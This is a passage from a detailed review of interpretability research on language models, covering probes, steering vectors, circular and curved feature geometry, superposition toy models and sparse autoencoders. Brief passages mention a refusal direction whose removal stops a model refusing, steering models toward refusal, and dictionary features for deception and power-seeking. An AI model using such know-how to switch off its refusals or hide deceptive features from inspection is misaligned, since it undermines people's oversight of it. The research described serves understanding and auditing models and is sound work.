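| Year a historical figure died | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Date of news headlines | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The nonlinear probe had 256 neurons and could have decoded a more complicated representation. It did little better than the linear probe, so most of the information either probe could find was already in linear form.

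A high score can still overstate what the model has learned, because the probe is also trained. In the largest Llama-2 model, the probe has 8,192 weights for each number it predicts, which is enough to learn a good deal by itself. Researchers use control tasks to measure how much. For example, they might assign every word at random to one of two made-up classes and train the same kind of probe to predict the class. The model can't have learned these classes, so any success comes from training the probe. A probe on real labels is informative only to the extent that it beats this control. Kantamneni and Tegmark used shuffled numbers as a similar check on their helix.

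Gurnee and Tegmark also worried that the model might have no map, only a separate direction for each country. A probe could then create a map itself by multiplying each country's direction by that country's latitude and adding up the results. To check, they left out one whole country at a time when training the probe. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location, which would be 0.5 by chance. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 for the countries left out. The probe usually put a missing country in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong absolute position. They took this as weak evidence that the model has a real map and the probe supplies the conversion into degrees, but conceded that the model might still be using groupings that cross national borders.

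None of this shows that the model uses the map, so Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for single neurons whose weights resembled the probe's direction. In the smallest Llama-2 model, they fixed one such neuron at different values while the model completed a sentence about when a famous work was written. The model's predicted decade changed with the neuron's value for the song, the film and the book they tried. This is causal evidence, though it covers one neuron and three examples.

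### Steering true and false

The usual way to get a steering vector is simpler than training a probe. Researchers collect one set of inputs that has the concept and another that lacks it, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Anything that varies equally in both sets averages out, but anything that tends to accompany the concept stays in the vector. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes this as contamination by factors that occur with the concept in the data.

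A direction that seems to represent truth may instead represent plausibility, because true sentences tend to be more probable text. Marks and Tegmark (2023) designed their data in *The Geometry of Truth* with this problem in mind. They wrote simple statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means and which of two numbers is larger, along with negated versions of the first two kinds. Negation helps separate truth from plausibility because a model assigns a high probability to "France" after "Paris is not in", which makes the probable sentence false. They also built a control set of texts that made no factual claims and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word.

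Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words in the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on the control set did worse than chance on some of the factual data. So the models represented something that correlates with truth across quite different topics and is more than plausibility. It may not be truth exactly, since Marks and Tegmark say they could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" with such uncontroversial statements.

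The direction also became more general in larger models. The smallest model grouped comparisons by surface details, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the mid-sized model, true statements with "larger" and true statements with "smaller" pointed in opposite directions, and in the largest they pointed the same way. This fits Olah's forecast that concepts become crisper as models improve, though the evidence covers only one concept in one family of models.

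Marks and Tegmark then tried to make the models treat false statements as true. They gave a model a statement that mistranslated a Spanish word, asked whether it was true or false, and added a direction to a few of the model's activations. In their measure of the effect, 0 means the answer did not change, and 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones.

| Data used to find the direction | Method | Effect, 13 billion | Effect, 70 billion |
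|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Probe | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | Probe | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Probe | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The probes and the differences of averages classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the 13-billion-parameter model their effects differed by a factor of up to 14. The researchers explain this the same way as the two-dimensional example above, in which a trained probe tilts away from the concept's own direction to avoid interference from other concepts.

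The last row of the table also raises a problem for steering tests. The direction found from likely and unlikely text was a poor guide to truth in general, but steering with it strongly changed the model's verdicts. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this. They suspect it worked because truth and probability are highly correlated (0.95) for these statements. If so, the experiment changed the model's answers about truth by changing something other than its representation of truth, and a direction can pass a steering test even if its label is wrong.

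### Later studies

Researchers have since found directions for many concepts in newer open models. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Agarwal and colleagues that examined hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness. In a 28-layer model, probing and steering worked best around layer 15. Other groups have reported directions for political outlook and relations between general and specific terms.

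Steering has proved less dependable than these lists suggest. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links its failures to the limits of treating concepts as straight lines, but adds that a rough approximation is often good enough. The word "direction" can also obscure the details of a method. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Arditi and colleagues, who found a vector that governs whether a model refuses a request. To make the model refuse, Arditi and colleagues added the vector, so its length affected the result. To stop the model refusing, they removed the part of its activations that lay along the vector, which doesn't depend on the vector's length. Both interventions worked, but they support slightly different claims about what the model stores.

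These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The results show that linear concepts are common in language models, and the strongest systems very likely have some too. But nobody can infer from an eight-billion-parameter model what share of a frontier model's concepts are linear.

### Days in a circle

The best-known counterexample to the idea that each concept is stored as a single direction comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. They counted a feature only if it was irreducible, meaning that no rotation or shift could split it into two independent parts or into two parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would fail this test if they varied independently, because they would then be two separate features.

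In two language models, the days of the week lie in order around one circle, with Sunday next to Monday, and the months of the year lie around another, with December next to January. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" fall slightly towards Sunday.

To test whether models use the circles, the team gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B solved 143 of 144 month problems and 29 of 49 weekday problems, while Mistral 7B solved 125 and 31. The researchers then moved the activations for the starting day to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything else in those activations with an average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in all the activations from a prompt that contained the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, so it seems unable to calculate with them.

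A circle affects the three linear claims differently. People can still read it with linear probes, one for each of its two coordinates. But steering by adding a fixed vector fails. If January is at (1, 0) and July at (−1, 0), the step "six months later" from January is (−2, 0). Adding the same step to July gives (−3, 0), which is even further from January instead of back at it. A half-turn works from every month. The claim that activations are sums of features still holds if the terms can be planes as well as lines, as Engels and colleagues propose. They are willing to call the circles linear in that broader sense.

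### Sequences stored by size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a case that the amendment does not cover. They trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a single running vector, to repeat lists of up to nine random symbols. The obvious linear solution gives each position its own part of the vector, and networks with 1,024 dimensions had learned it. When the team replaced the part for one position with the same part from another list, the network repeated the altered list correctly every time.

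In networks with 48 or 64 dimensions, the same intervention never worked, though these networks repeated at least 95% of lists correctly. They stored every symbol along the same directions and marked its position by size. The digits of 372 work similarly, since they all come from the same set and only their scale shows which is the tens digit. Multiplying 372 by a fixed number won't extract the 7. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion, because you have to peel off the larger layers to reach the smaller ones. Once they had guessed the scheme, they could replace a symbol at a chosen position by adding the right difference at the right scale. This worked 83% of the time in the smallest networks and 87% in the next size up.

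This refutes the strong version of the hypothesis, but its scope is narrow because the networks were tiny, were not transformers, and used the onion alone only when they were short of space. The onion edits also worked 94% of the time in the largest networks, where the linear description was perfect, so two quite different descriptions can both pass a causal test on the same network.

### Counting characters along a curve

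*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) is the most detailed study of a curved representation and the one closest to a commercial system. It examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives text as tokens and has no view of the page, so it has to count the characters so far in the current line, work out the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits in the space left.

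When the team averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that needs about six dimensions. A linear probe still explains 98.5% of the variation in the count, so a probe's success doesn't show that the model keeps the count along a line. Replacing only the curve's six dimensions with the values for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. Deleting them did much more harm where the next token was a line break than anywhere else.

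The curve avoids problems that simpler arrangements would have. If 150 counts lay along a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart or the largest would need enormous activations. Giving each count its own dimension would use too many dimensions. When the team simulated points on a sphere that attract their near neighbours and repel all the others, the points settled into the same kind of rippling curve.

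The curve also lets the model detect the end of the line. An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying them together. Because count and width lie on curves, the head can rotate one so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and the product then peaks just before the limit. If they were stored as plain numbers along a straight line, the product would keep growing as the text filled the line. Several heads perform this rotation with different offsets, because one head alone can't distinguish, for example, 5 characters remaining from 17. In the model's late layers, the space remaining and the length of the next word lie at right angles, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

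Gurnee and colleagues used this account to construct an illusion. Some of the counting heads also attend to the symbols "@@", which appear in listings of code changes. When the team put those symbols into ordinary prose, the heads attended to them instead, which disrupted the line break even though the line was no longer than before. The team tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had only a moderate effect, and the few with a large effect came mostly from code. Like the bracket errors that Gao and colleagues predicted, the illusion supports the account. The account is still incomplete because the team did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

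### Whether curvature matters

Curved representations are evidence against the simplest form of the hypothesis, but so far they are hardly any evidence against intelligibility. A circle of months is at least as easy to understand as twelve unrelated directions. The curve is also the simpler description of the character count, because a method that looks only for straight directions breaks it into ten overlapping pieces. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of understanding a model through such pieces a "complexity tax". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the linear hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law, which seems right.

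Curved representations are harder to find. A probe can explain 98.5% of the variation and still have the shape wrong, so a good fit does not reveal the error. Gurnee and colleagues began with such probes but made no progress until they used a dictionary of learned directions to work out what to look for, partly because they did not yet know that the model tracks the current count and the line width separately. In all these cases, people also knew the order of the days, months, positions or counts in advance. Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 groups of directions in GPT-2 and found few interpretable features with more than one dimension. They could not say whether such features are rare or whether they had failed to recognise them.

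A correct shape may also be only part of the mechanism. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes four months after June, with gaps of up to 95 months. It answered 36.3% correctly. Feucht and colleagues had earlier found that the model does this sum using circles for ordinary decimal numbers, with June as 6, rather than a circle of twelve months. Todd and colleagues trained a small add-on to the model to move its internal numbers closer to perfect circles, without rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from training on the answers.

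That strongly supports the account of the circles. But when the researchers copied only the improved circles into the original model, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. They recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions that training had changed most. So the training had also altered something outside the circles that the model needs and the published description omits.

Researchers have not found the form in which language models store some knowledge. In 2025 work summarised by Lee and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues tested whether a single linear map could turn a model's activations for one thing into its activations for a related thing. This worked for countries and their capitals, which often appear together in the training text. It failed for companies and their chief executives, which appear together less often, even though earlier work had found that models learn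 both relations well. The relation between a company and its chief executive is familiar to people, but Lee and colleagues list the form in which the model stores it as "not found".

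## Superposition: how a network could store more concepts than it has neurons

If concepts are directions, single neurons are the easiest directions to check. Checking them worked for many neurons in image models, but not for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In 2020, Olah and colleagues generated images to excite it and got whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They concluded that the neuron wasn't detecting some subtle property that all of these share. Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, has since proposed a different interpretation.

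Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to follow. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, and nobody can study those separately.

Olah and colleagues found a clue to why some neurons respond to unrelated things. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars and little else. The next layer has no such neuron and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing can't come from a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues suggested that mixing saves neurons, and that later layers can still detect which one is present as long as dogs and cars seldom appear together. They called this superposition, and it became the main explanation of why single neurons look unreadable.

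### Three features in two dimensions

A layer with two dimensions outputs only two numbers, so it may seem unable to hold three features. But suppose that the features have directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The overlap between two directions of length one is their product wᵢ·wⱼ, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Here it is −1/2 for every pair. If the features have strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, the layer holds h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃. To read the first feature, the next layer computes

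w₁·h = x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2

The last two terms are interference from the other features. The next layer applies the threshold max(0, x), which sets negative readings to zero.

| Strengths (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Readings before the threshold | Readings after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

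The network recovers a single feature perfectly when no others are present. When two equally strong features are present, it recovers each at half strength. If one is less than half as strong as the other, the network loses the weaker one entirely. Three equally strong features cancel out, leaving the layer in the same state as if none were present, so no method of reading the layer could distinguish the two cases.

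The half-strength readings are less serious, because a more elaborate reader could solve for x₁ and x₂ exactly if given that x₃ was zero. How much a layer stores therefore depends on what reads it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example with two features in one dimension, h = x₁ − x₂. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A threshold on h recovers the first feature and a threshold on −h recovers the second, unless both are 1. When p is 1%, the thresholds explain about 99% of the variation in each feature, whereas a linear probe can never explain more than half, however rare the features are. So a linear probe can do badly on a feature that the network can easily read with its own thresholds.

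In the same example, if the network used the whole dimension for one feature and always output zero for the other, its average squared error would be p, or 0.01. If the two features shared the dimension, both readings would be wrong whenever both features were present, so the error would be 2p², or 0.0002. Sharing is worse only if each feature is present more than half the time.

### Room in high dimensions

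In d dimensions, at most d directions can all be perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Two directions chosen at random typically overlap by about 1/√d. If the space is rotated so that one of them lies along the first axis, the overlap is the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that direction's d coordinates sum to one, so each square averages 1/d, and a typical coordinate is about 1/√d in size. The typical overlap is 0.7 in two dimensions and 0.011 in 8,192 dimensions, the width of the largest Llama-2 model's residual stream.

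If a layer with d dimensions can tolerate overlaps up to a small size ε, it has room for at least exp(dε²/4) directions, by a standard argument. With 8,192 dimensions and overlaps of at most 0.1, that is more than 700 million directions.

Small overlaps add up, though, when many features are active at once. If k other features are active at strength one, their interference partly cancels and usually comes to about √(k/d). In 8,192 dimensions this is 0.11 for 100 active features and 0.5 for 2,000. In the worst case nothing cancels and the total is about k/√d, so even 100 features could produce a false reading as strong as a real one. A linear reader that must work for every combination of k features therefore needs a width of roughly k². Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Garg and colleagues that no choice of directions does much better. Methods from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics,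 search for a small set of features that accounts for h. They need a width only roughly proportional to k, but a single layer can't carry out such a search.

Superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that most features are absent from most inputs. This is plausible for language. Most tokens have nothing to do with Martin Luther King, for example, and language models also store information about people who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens.

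### Training small networks to share

None of this shows that training would find such an arrangement. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this on networks small enough to inspect completely. Each input was a list of made-up feature values. Each value was zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list x into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it:

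h = Wx, x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, so the team could read them directly from the weights. Training minimised Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance the team assigned to feature i.

With five features to store in two dimensions, the network kept more of them as they became sparser. When the features were always present, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Similar networks without the threshold in the output never stored more features than they had dimensions, at any level of sparsity.

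The loss explains the difference. When a single feature is fully active, the loss for that input, added up over all the features that it could be, is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − max(0, ‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ max(0, wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum is the loss from dropping features or storing them weakly, and the second is the loss from interference. When b is zero, the interference loss is zero wherever the overlap is negative, which is why opposite pairs appear first. Neighbours in a pentagon overlap by about +0.3, so the network learns negative values of b to cut off the small false readings.

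Elhage and colleagues considered a network with two features but only one dimension to store them in. They calculated the loss for each way of storing the features and confirmed that the best one changes abruptly as the features' sparsity and importance vary.

They also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had:

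Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length one. For the triangle above, this gives 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, as expected for three features sharing two dimensions. The trained features clustered at a few such fractions: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for a twisted cube called a square antiprism. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons repelling one another would settle on a sphere.

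The team thought this geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and suspected that some of it was peculiar to their set-up. Later work supports that suspicion. A similar model with a different objective formed large blocks of overlapping features instead of small shapes. In other models, correlated features formed clusters and rings.

In these first networks the compressed layer had no thresholds, so its individual coordinates had no particular meaning, as in a transformer's residual stream. When the team added thresholds there, features began to line up with neurons. Neurons with one meaning formed when features were common, and polysemantic neurons replaced them as features became rarer. Some networks had both kinds, as InceptionV1 does. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced many of the main results, although Redwood found that the boundaries between regimes depend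 heavily on the activation function.

### Computing with shared neurons

A network also has to compute new features from those it has stored. Elhage and colleagues studied this by training networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which could now be negative. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). A network with 40 neurons could handle 20 features this way. When the team trained 40-neuron networks on 100 sparse features, each neuron responded to several features, and the networks represented more features than they had neurons.

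The team traced how this works in one smaller network. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2a − b/2) and sends half its output to the answer for a and twice its output to the answer for b. When b is −1 and a is 0, the neuron outputs 0.5. The answer for b is then 1, which is correct, and the answer for a is wrong by only 0.25. When a is 1 and b is 0, the answer for a is correct, but the answer for b is 4 when it should be 0. A second neuron corrects this by strongly inhibiting b's answer whenever a is positive. This pushes b's answer below 0, and the final threshold sets it to 0.

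Many of the shared neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate such a neuron most strongly would think it had a single meaning, because the other features appear only at weaker activations. Researchers had already noticed this pattern in language models.

There are also mathematical limits on such sharing, which Shi and colleagues review. Adler and Shavit studied networks that take a set of yes-or-no features and compute whether both features in particular pairs are present. A layer of width m can store exponentially many features, but a network with a few such layers can compute at most about m²/log m of these pairs. This is because the weights have to specify which pairs to compute, and the number of weights grows only as m². The limit applies to designs that must be able to compute any list of pairs, so a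 particular list could take fewer neurons. Still, it suggests that a network can usefully compute far fewer features than it has directions available.

Training doesn't always find these solutions. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply max(0, x) to each of 100 sparse features. It did better than a network that handled 50 perfectly and ignored the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the task had accidentally included some linear mixing of the inputs, and that the advantage disappeared without it. On a corrected version of the task, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that a network trained on squared error handled only half the features. When they penalised large errors more heavily, the network shared neurons between features, using five to seven neurons for each feature and each neuron for ten to twelve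 features. Language models minimise a different loss from either of these, so it is unclear which of the results applies to them.

### Simple concepts, long lists

If the theory is right, a network's individual neurons can be hard to interpret even though each of its concepts is simple. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a trained network roughly imitates a much larger one, in which every feature has its own neuron and few neurons are active at once. The larger network might be quite readable. The way a real network stores its concepts could then make it opaque even if the concepts themselves aren't alien, which would be a fairly mundane explanation for Yudkowsky's inscrutable matrices. But the toy models don't show whether real features are familiar to people, because the team supplied the features as bare numbers. Elhage and colleagues expect that people might not initially understand some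 features, such as chemical structures useful for predicting how proteins fold.

Researchers would need a list of the imagined larger network's features to understand it, and the list would have to be complete to rule out a danger. A model that knows about the world will have features for deception, so Elhage and colleagues hoped only to make narrower claims, such as that none of these features takes part in certain circuits.

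Superposition makes the list of features hard to compile. Researchers can't simply find one feature, remove its direction and look for the next in what remains, because the directions overlap and removing one damages other features. In the triangle, removing w₁ leaves the other two features pointing in exactly opposite directions.

The list of features may also be too long for people to read. The rarer features are, the more of them a layer can hold, and language is full of rare things. If a network had ten million features and a person spent one minute on each, labelling them would take about 80 working years, not counting the time needed to study how they connect.

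When features overlap, a weight that serves one pair of features also links unrelated ones. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these accidental links interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to moving from explaining what a model did on one input to explaining the whole model.

Elhage and colleagues saw two basic ways to deal with superposition, which could also be combined. One is to train networks without it. A simple penalty on activations eliminated superposition in their toy models but raised the loss, and the sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues needed far more compute to run for the same ability. The other is to train the network as usual and then search for its feature directions, as sparse autoencoders are meant to do.

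### Superposition in trained models

The toy models assume that features are directions, that they are sparse, and that the network benefits from preserving each one. Researchers also know the toy models' features in advance, but they don't know the features of a trained language model, which makes superposition much harder to demonstrate there.

Polysemantic neurons aren't enough to demonstrate superposition, because they can arise in other ways. If two features lie along the axes of a two-neuron layer and both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but their directions are still at right angles and the features don't interfere. Lecomte and colleagues showed that neurons can also become polysemantic by accident, when several features start out on the same neuron and training leaves them there, even if the network has more than enough neurons to represent each feature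 separately. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real model. Shi and colleagues therefore call features superposed only if their directions overlap and a single decoder can recover all of them to a stated accuracy.

Some of the better evidence comes from the end of language models, where the unembedding gives each token in the vocabulary a direction, usually with far more tokens than dimensions. Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that if the loss comes mainly from interference, it should fall in proportion to 1/d, where d is the model's width, because the squared overlaps between directions average 1/d. In open models they found that it fell as roughly 1/d^0.91, which is close to the prediction but doesn't show that interference is the cause. They also treated tokens as the features and did not examine the intermediate layers, where a model would hold most of its concepts.

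The evidence for those layers is more indirect. In a 2023 study of the Pythia language models, Gurnee and colleagues found early-layer neurons that responded to a particular compound word and also to unrelated phrases. For one compound, adding the activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other phrases they tested. The researchers interpreted this as superposition, which predicts such a pattern, but they did not try to show that the layer held more features than neurons.

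The theory also predicts that superposition makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to make a network fail. If features overlap, an attacker can change many of them slightly so that their interference adds up on one target. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Stevinson and colleagues found that once a small artificial classifier had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks on it failed. Results from ordinary networks conflict. One group's measurements suggest that networks trained to resist attacks have less superposition, while another group found that such networks can use more features. Both groups relied on sparse autoencoders, so errors in the autoencoders could have affected either result.

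A direct test would be to recover more features than dimensions from a middle layer and confirm that each feature is real. Researchers have trained autoencoders with tens of millions of entries on single layers of language models, but they choose the number of entries in advance, and many entries probably overlap.

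## Sparse autoencoders and the features they find

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of another network. It learns to approximate each activation vector by combining a few directions from a large dictionary. Unlike a probe, it is trained without labels or a list of concepts. Researchers hope the directions it learns will be the features that the layer represents in superposition, and they find out what those directions represent only after training.

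### Learning a dictionary

The autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a strength for each dictionary entry:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The decoder then adds up the entries' directions dᵢ in proportion to their strengths:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over a large sample of activations:

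‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the total strength of the active entries, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Without the length ‖dᵢ‖, the autoencoder could lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by pairing tiny strengths with very long directions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used this loss on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic.

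The triangle of three features in two dimensions shows why the penalty is necessary. Its directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ sum to zero, so adding the same amount of all three changes nothing. The vector (1, 0), which is w₁, therefore also equals 2w₁ + w₂ + w₃ and 3w₁ + 2w₂ + 2w₃. All three expressions reconstruct the vector perfectly, but their total strengths are 1, 4 and 7, so the penalty is smallest for the first.

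This assumes that the description with the fewest active features is the one the model uses. The assumption is reasonable if the superposition hypothesis is right, because superposition works only when few features are active at once, but nothing in the training tests it.

Later versions enforce sparsity in other ways. A top-k autoencoder keeps the k largest strengths, often 32 or 64, and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each entry and penalises the number of active entries instead of their total strength. This lets the number of active entries vary from token to token (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*).

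### Labels and tests

Training gives each entry a direction but no label. To label an entry, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most and ask a language model what they have in common. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 such passages per entry. They then showed a second copy of GPT-4o-mini only the label and 100 passages, half of which activated the entry, and asked it to identify that half. The label's score is the fraction of passages the second copy classified correctly, so random guessing averages 0.5.

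This test is lenient towards labels that are too broad. Suppose an entry is active in one passage in a thousand, and its label fits all of those passages and 5% of the others. The label would score 97.5%, yet the entry would be inactive in about 98% of the passages the label fits.

Steering is a separate test, in which researchers fix the entry's strength at some value while the model runs, often well above anything it reaches on ordinary text, and check whether the output changes as the label predicts. The autoencoder trains only on the activations of one layer, not on what the model does with them later. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) therefore argued that sensible effects on the output must come from the model rather than from the dictionary's training.

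### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, which they considered about the simplest language model that nobody understood. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on eight billion activation vectors and focused on one with 4,096. Cunningham and colleagues had described much the same method a month earlier in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

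One of the 4,096 entries responds to Arabic script. Tokens in Arabic script are 0.13% of the training tokens, but they make up 81% of the tokens that activate the entry and 98% of those that activate it strongly. Setting the entry to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When the team held the entry at its maximum while the model continued a list of the numbers 1 to 10, the model produced text that fitted the label "Arabic script". The entry misses some Arabic, such as the prefix "al-", which activates a different entry.

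The team chose this example partly because a computer can recognise Arabic characters, which made the label easy to check. To judge the typical entry, one member rated a sample of entries and neurons without knowing which were which. He could usually find a specific description that fit both the strong and weak activations of an entry, and he did far better with entries than with neurons.

Templeton and colleagues then tried the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, using activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. They trained dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the entries were dead, meaning they stayed inactive over a sample of ten million tokens. That left about 12 million in use.

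The best-known entry responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Almost all the passages that activate it most strongly mention the bridge. It also responds to descriptions of the bridge in other languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and to photographs, although the team trained the dictionary only on text. When they fixed the entry's activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

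The Golden Gate Bridge feature also activates, more weakly, on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because most of the time that this feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues reply, in effect, that the strongest activations matter most to the model's behaviour. That is probably true, but steering a feature at ten times its maximum activation tests only the extreme end of its range, so it is weak evidence about what the feature does in ordinary text.

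A feature for errors in code passed more varied tests. It responds to a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responds to division by zero and to calls with the wrong type of input. When the team raised the feature's activation on a correct program, the model produced a false error message. When they set it far below zero on a program with an error, the model predicted the output the program would have produced without the error. Another feature responds to functions that add, including those that add only by calling another function. Raising its activation while the model read a function that multiplies 1 by 2 made the model answer 3 and describe the function as returning a sum.

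These results count against the expectation that a network's concepts would be alien. "A mistake in this code" is an abstract idea, and the autoencoder found it without anyone specifying it in advance. But the team picked these entries because they were easy to interpret, so the examples can't show how common such entries are. The dictionaries also contain entries for deception and power-seeking. Templeton and colleagues warn against overinterpreting these, since a model can have an entry for lying even if it never lies.

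By 2026 researchers outside the large companies could download dictionaries for many open models, including Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope, a set for Alibaba's Qwen3 family. He et al. trained another set for Qwen3, which they planned to release in the following months. They trained separate dictionaries, with about 16,000 or 65,000 entries each, at three places in every layer of two models. For the smallest model, which has 28 layers, the larger dictionaries total about 5.5 million entries, but each one is still hundreds of times smaller than the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. As a test, they looked for entries that were active while a model refused to help with hacking. Steering with selected entries pushed the models towards refusing, though the standard for a refusal was fairly loose, since any answer containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" counted.

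### Dictionaries for networks that learned nothing

Readable features would be poor evidence about a model if sparse autoencoders produced them from any network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, the feature labels scored about as well on the random copies as on the trained models.

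The labelling procedure does not succeed on everything. When Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so that even the same word never looked the same twice, the label scores dropped almost to chance. A random network with ordinary inputs still receives text, and text has structure of its own. If an input is a sum of a few features, x = Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

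Wx = Σᵢ zᵢ(Wdᵢ)

This is the same set of features, at the same strengths, in new directions. An autoencoder can find them, and an entry for the word "nature" would then correctly describe the random network's activations, even though the network had not learned that feature. A real layer also applies nonlinear functions, but in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers preserve this sort of structure or even sharpen it.

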